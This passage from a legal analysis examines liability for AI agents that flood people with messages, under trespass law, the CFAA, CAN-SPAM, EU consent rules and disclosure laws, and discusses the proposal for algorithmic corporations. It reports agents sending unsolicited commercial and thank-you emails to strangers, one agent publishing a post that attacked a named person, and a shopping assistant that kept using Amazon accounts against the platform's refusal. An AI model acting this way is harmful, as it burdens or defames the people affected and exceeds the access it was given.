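Six mailings to 35,000 addresses make at most 210,000 emails. At one minute each and $30 an hour, the assumptions used earlier for unwanted mail, reading them would take 3,500 hours and cost $105,000. None of that would have counted toward this kind of claim, which protects people's machines, even though the main burden of a flood falls on the people themselves.

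The court distinguished Hamidi from commercial spammers, one of whom had allegedly sent America Online's customers more than 60 million messages in ten months, about 600 times Hamidi's highest possible rate. Spam on that scale used up storage and processing power. The court also discussed a case from 2000 in which a company's robot visited eBay about 100,000 times a day. Those visits made up under 2 per cent of eBay's traffic, but the judge stopped the robot because other companies might copy it and together overload the site.

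Intel couldn't show that anyone was likely to copy Hamidi. A platform suing over AI agents might find this easier, since thousands of operators can run the same software. It would still have to show that the combined traffic threatened its computers, and one email a day from each of iLands' 81,000 agents would be negligible for Gmail.

The ruling left other claims open, including defamation and interference with a contract. These depend on what a message says, so a single message can be enough. Scott Shambaugh, for instance, could sue over just the post in which the agent MJ Rathbun attacked him, but he would have to identify the operator and prove that the post was defamatory.

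### A union fills three executives' inboxes

In September 2009 the home builder Pulte fired a construction worker. The Laborers' International Union of North America claimed the company had punished him for wearing a union T-shirt. According to Pulte, the union then directed thousands of calls and emails at the company's sales offices and three of its executives. The union hired an auto-dialling service and let members send emails through the union's server. Pulte's system limited the number of emails in an inbox, so once the inboxes filled, employees could no longer reach their business mail or write to customers.

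Pulte sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against computer crime, which also allows private lawsuits. The Act distinguishes getting into a computer without authorization ("access") from sending something that intentionally damages one ("transmission"). In *Pulte Homes, Inc. v. Laborers' International Union* (2011), Judge Deborah Cook, writing for the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the access claim but let the transmission claim proceed.

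The access claim failed because Pulte let anyone call or email it without a password. Pulte complained about the number of messages but never alleged that sending one or several would have been unauthorized.

The transmission claim requires damage, which the Act defines as any impairment to the "integrity or availability" of data or a system. Cook reasoned that a flood of messages causes damage if it keeps people from receiving or sending some of their own. The sender must also have the conscious purpose of causing that damage, but need not foresee its exact effects. Pulte could plausibly allege such a purpose because the union had aimed its messages at a few people, used an auto-dialler and urged its members to "fight back".

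This was a ruling on whether the case could continue. The court assumed that Pulte's allegations were true and did not find that the union had broken the law. It also refused to order the union to stop, because labour law required Pulte to try to negotiate and the company had sued within 48 hours of its first complaint.

### Four agent floods under the two rulings

The rulings come from different courts and concern different laws, but both courts judged a flood mainly by its effect on a system. The table applies the rulings to cases described earlier. No court has decided any of these cases.

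| Flood | Did it impair a system? | Did a person intend that? | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Village's thank-you emails | No | No | Both claims fail |
| iLands agents' emails to Jeff Sebo | No sign of it | No sign of it | Both claims fail |
| OpenAI's agents' requests to Wikimedia | Possibly, if they contributed to the outage in May | No sign of it | Trespass is arguable, but transmission is doubtful |
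| The subscription emails that Fortra described | Yes, if victims couldn't find or use their mail | Apparently | The transmission claim is plausible |

The main obstacle to a transmission claim is proving that the operator intended the damage. An operator who wants customers doesn't usually want to disable their inboxes by filling them. A plaintiff has better evidence of intent if the operator learns that an agent is doing this and leaves it running, but knowing about damage is still different from intending it. A private plaintiff usually also has to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year, and Sebo's 40 emails, at 50 cents each, cost him only $20.

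### When the user agrees and the platform refuses

Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, has an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of covertly accessing customers' accounts and ignoring repeated requests to stop. Of the three permissions, the assistant had the principal's but not the platform's.

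In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon. According to JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, the judge distinguished the user's consent from the platform's authorization and found that Perplexity lost its right of access when Amazon withdrew permission.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban on 4 August. According to McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the court thought Amazon was unlikely to win against Perplexity under the CFAA. That law applies to a person who accesses a computer. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and considered the user to be the one who accessed Amazon with it. For the same reason, it thought Amazon's claim under California's computer-access law was unlikely to succeed.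 The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could make criminals of ordinary people who use agents.

On 10 September the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the assistant, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). That left the August ruling in place and the case undecided, because the appeals court had ruled only on the temporary ban and sent the rest back to the lower court.

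In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit left Amazon free to restrict access through its terms of service, and it did not decide that a user's permission overrides a platform's refusal. Amazon could presumably close the account of a customer who uses a forbidden agent, or sue that customer for breach of contract. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether users might now face the computer-access claims that Perplexity escaped. He also expects courts to look more closely at how much an agent's maker helps the user, since a maker that helps enough may count as the one acting.

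That point could matter for iLands. Comet reached Amazon through the user's own computer, and Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes greater risk for agents that don't work that way. PawLogic runs its agents' software itself, so it would be odd to treat a user who knew nothing about an email as its only sender. The Ninth Circuit also expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, such as tort claims.

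### What US spam law requires

The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 is the main federal law on unwanted email. It covers messages whose primary purpose is to advertise or promote a commercial product or service. Even a single email can break it. The sender doesn't need the recipient's consent, but a commercial email must have accurate sender information and an honest subject line, identify itself as an advertisement, and include a postal address and a working way to opt out. Once a recipient opts out, the sender has ten business days to stop.

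Under the Act, a *sender* is a person who initiates a message that promotes their own product, service or website. Someone can initiate a message by sending it or by paying or inducing another person to send it, and one message can have several initiators. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Power Ventures had used its customers' Facebook accounts to promote itself to their friends. The Ninth Circuit held that the customers, Power Ventures and Facebook had all initiated the resulting emails. An operator therefore can't escape the Act merely by having an agent write from someone else's account.

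An iLands agent that offers a stranger research for $25 is advertising a service, so its email probably falls under the Act. It is less clear who the sender is. If each user is a separate sender, a professor who opts out of one agent's emails can still get a first offer from each of the others. If PawLogic is the sender, one opt-out request should stop the offers from every agent.

PawLogic might argue that it merely relays mail for its users. The Act's exception for routine conveyance applies only when "another person" has chosen the recipients or supplied their addresses. If the agent finds a professor by itself, the exception may not apply, because an agent is not a person. No court seems to have ruled on this.

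The AI Village's thank-you notes probably fall outside most of the Act because they sold nothing. They included the project's web address, but a link in a signature hardly makes advertising the main purpose of a letter. Sending Rob Pike an unwanted note may therefore not have violated the federal spam law. Hamidi's emails would also have fallen outside it.

The Act also imposes higher penalties on those who use automated methods to register multiple email accounts for unlawful commercial mail, which covers one form of Sybil attack. Penalties can exceed $50,000 per email. Recipients can't sue under the Act themselves and have to rely on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), other government authorities or an internet access provider to enforce it.

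### Consent first in the European Union

Unlike American law, Article 13 of the EU's ePrivacy Directive generally requires a business to get a person's consent before sending them marketing by email. The main exception lets a business email existing customers about similar products, provided they can easily object. Alice's agent could therefore offer a first edition to a past customer in Paris, but not to Bob if he lived there and had never dealt with the shop. EU countries may set different rules for marketing email to companies.

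This rule comes closest of any of these laws to enforcing the recipient's permission, because it applies to the first message, whereas an American recipient can opt out only after receiving one. But it covers only direct marketing. In a 2021 case about advertisements in email inboxes, the EU's highest court looked for a commercial purpose, which a sincere thank-you note lacks. The General Data Protection Regulation may still apply, because an agent that looks up someone's address is processing personal data, and its operator needs a legal ground for that.

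### Duties to disclose an AI

Several laws now require some agents to reveal that they are not human.

| Law | In force since | Who has to disclose | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's bot law | July 2019 | Anyone using a bot to mislead people online | When the deception is meant to sell something or influence a vote |
| Utah's AI disclosure law | May 2024, revised in 2025 | Businesses dealing with consumers | Usually when the consumer clearly asks |
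| Maine's chatbot law | September 2025 | Businesses dealing with consumers | When a reasonable consumer might think the chatbot was human |
| Article 50 of the EU AI Act | August 2026 | The company that provides the AI system | By the first interaction, unless it is obvious |

California's law defines "online" as appearing on a public-facing website or application, so it may not cover private email. It also imposes no duty on an operator who isn't trying to deceive anyone.

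Article 50 is broader because it requires no intent to deceive. If a system is meant to interact directly with people, its provider must design it so that they learn it is an AI. The Village's emails, which carried such a notice, would probably have met this standard. A single cold email is less clearly a direct interaction than a chatbot conversation is. Article 50 also requires operators to label AI-generated text published to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

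These duties don't limit how many messages an agent may send, and they generally don't require it to name its operator. Bob could learn that an agent had written to him and still not know whom to sue. The postal address that CAN-SPAM requires would be more useful to him.

### Whose act was it?

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which nearly every US state has adopted, defines an *electronic agent* as a program that acts without a person reviewing each action. Its drafters treated such a program as the tool of whoever uses it. Under the act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about it at the time.

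If Alice's agent accepts $400 for a book she would have sold for $500, she can't escape the sale merely because she never saw the offer. If she denies that the agent was hers, the buyer has to prove that it was. UETA allows any kind of evidence, including proof that a security procedure reliably identified her. A delegated token that names both Alice and the agent would help, as would a good log.

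But UETA governs transactions between parties who have agreed to deal electronically. Bob made no such agreement by receiving an unwanted email from the agent, so he would need a separate claim, such as negligence. He might argue that Alice gave the agent too much freedom or kept it running after complaints. A business can't easily avoid responsibility by blaming its software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

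These laws help the injured person only if they can find the operator. In the United States, a plaintiff can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court to make a platform hand over account records. For a few unwanted emails, the legal fees would far exceed the harm.

### A company for each agent

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes making this search unnecessary. It distinguishes two problems. *Thin identity* connects an AI's action to a responsible human. *Thick identity* picks out the AI agent itself as a lasting unit with coherent goals, so that the law can punish or reward the right one. Thick identity is hard to establish because an agent can copy itself, split its work among several models and disappear when the job is done.

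Their solution is the *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp. Like an ordinary company, it could own property, make contracts and be sued. AIs would run it, but its owners would have to be identifiable humans. Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, and an action would legally count as the A-corp's only if it carried that certificate. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could grant narrower permissions to other agents, as with delegated credentials.

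If Alice's mail agent worked for an A-corp, Bob could trace a certified email to the A-corp and then to her, without comparing writing styles or waiting for an anonymous confession. The A-corp would be liable for the harm and pay from its own assets. Alice might also be liable if she could reasonably have prevented it.

For thick identity, Arbel and colleagues rely on incentives. An AI needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal. If an A-corp could lose both in a lawsuit, its managers would have reason to obey the law and to share control only with agents that had the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would run out of resources. The authors assume only that AIs pursue goals and respond to consequences, not that they are conscious.

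The certificate works better for contracts than for floods of unwanted email. A seller can refuse an order that lacks one, so an agent has to identify itself to buy something. An unwanted email takes up Bob's time with or without a certificate, and an agent whose emails are likely to draw complaints has a strong incentive to leave it off. The proposal can settle who is liable for registered agents, but Bob would have to trace an unregistered one by existing methods.

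Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption won't be enough and want legal mandates at chokepoints such as access to US markets and computing power. Mail providers could create another chokepoint by applying the small starting allowance described earlier to uncertified agents. But the providers would still have trouble recognising an agent that used a person's account, and someone running a freely available model at home might never pass through a chokepoint.

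Even a registered agent might have little reason to behave. Take the earlier sender who made a $1 profit on a thousand emails. If a court would order the A-corp to pay the recipients' $500 in lost time, but only one such flood in a thousand ever reached court, the expected penalty would be

1/1,000 × $500 = $0.50

The flood would still be worth sending. The A-corp might also be unable to pay. Lelo, the iLands agent that sold jokes, started with tokens worth about $5. An agent that has nearly run out of resources may write to more strangers because it needs customers. A minimum deposit or compulsory insurance would help victims collect, but would make running an agent more expensive for hobbyists.

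Other scholars draw the opposite conclusion about companies run by software. Arbel and colleagues cite Lynn LoPucki, who argued for banning such companies because he expected them to be useful mostly for crime.

### No known penalty for an agent flood

As of November 2026, no court or regulator was publicly known to have penalised an operator for a flood of messages from AI agents. The closest precedents involve people who planned the messages themselves. In 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant Steve Kramer $6 million for faking the caller's number on automated calls that imitated President Biden's voice with AI. The same year, the security-camera company Verkada agreed to pay $2.95 million in a case that included FTC allegations of CAN-SPAM violations, such as ignoring requests to unsubscribe.

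Complaints have worked faster than the law so far. Sage and PawLogic both made changes after recipients objected, and neither is known to have acted under a court order.
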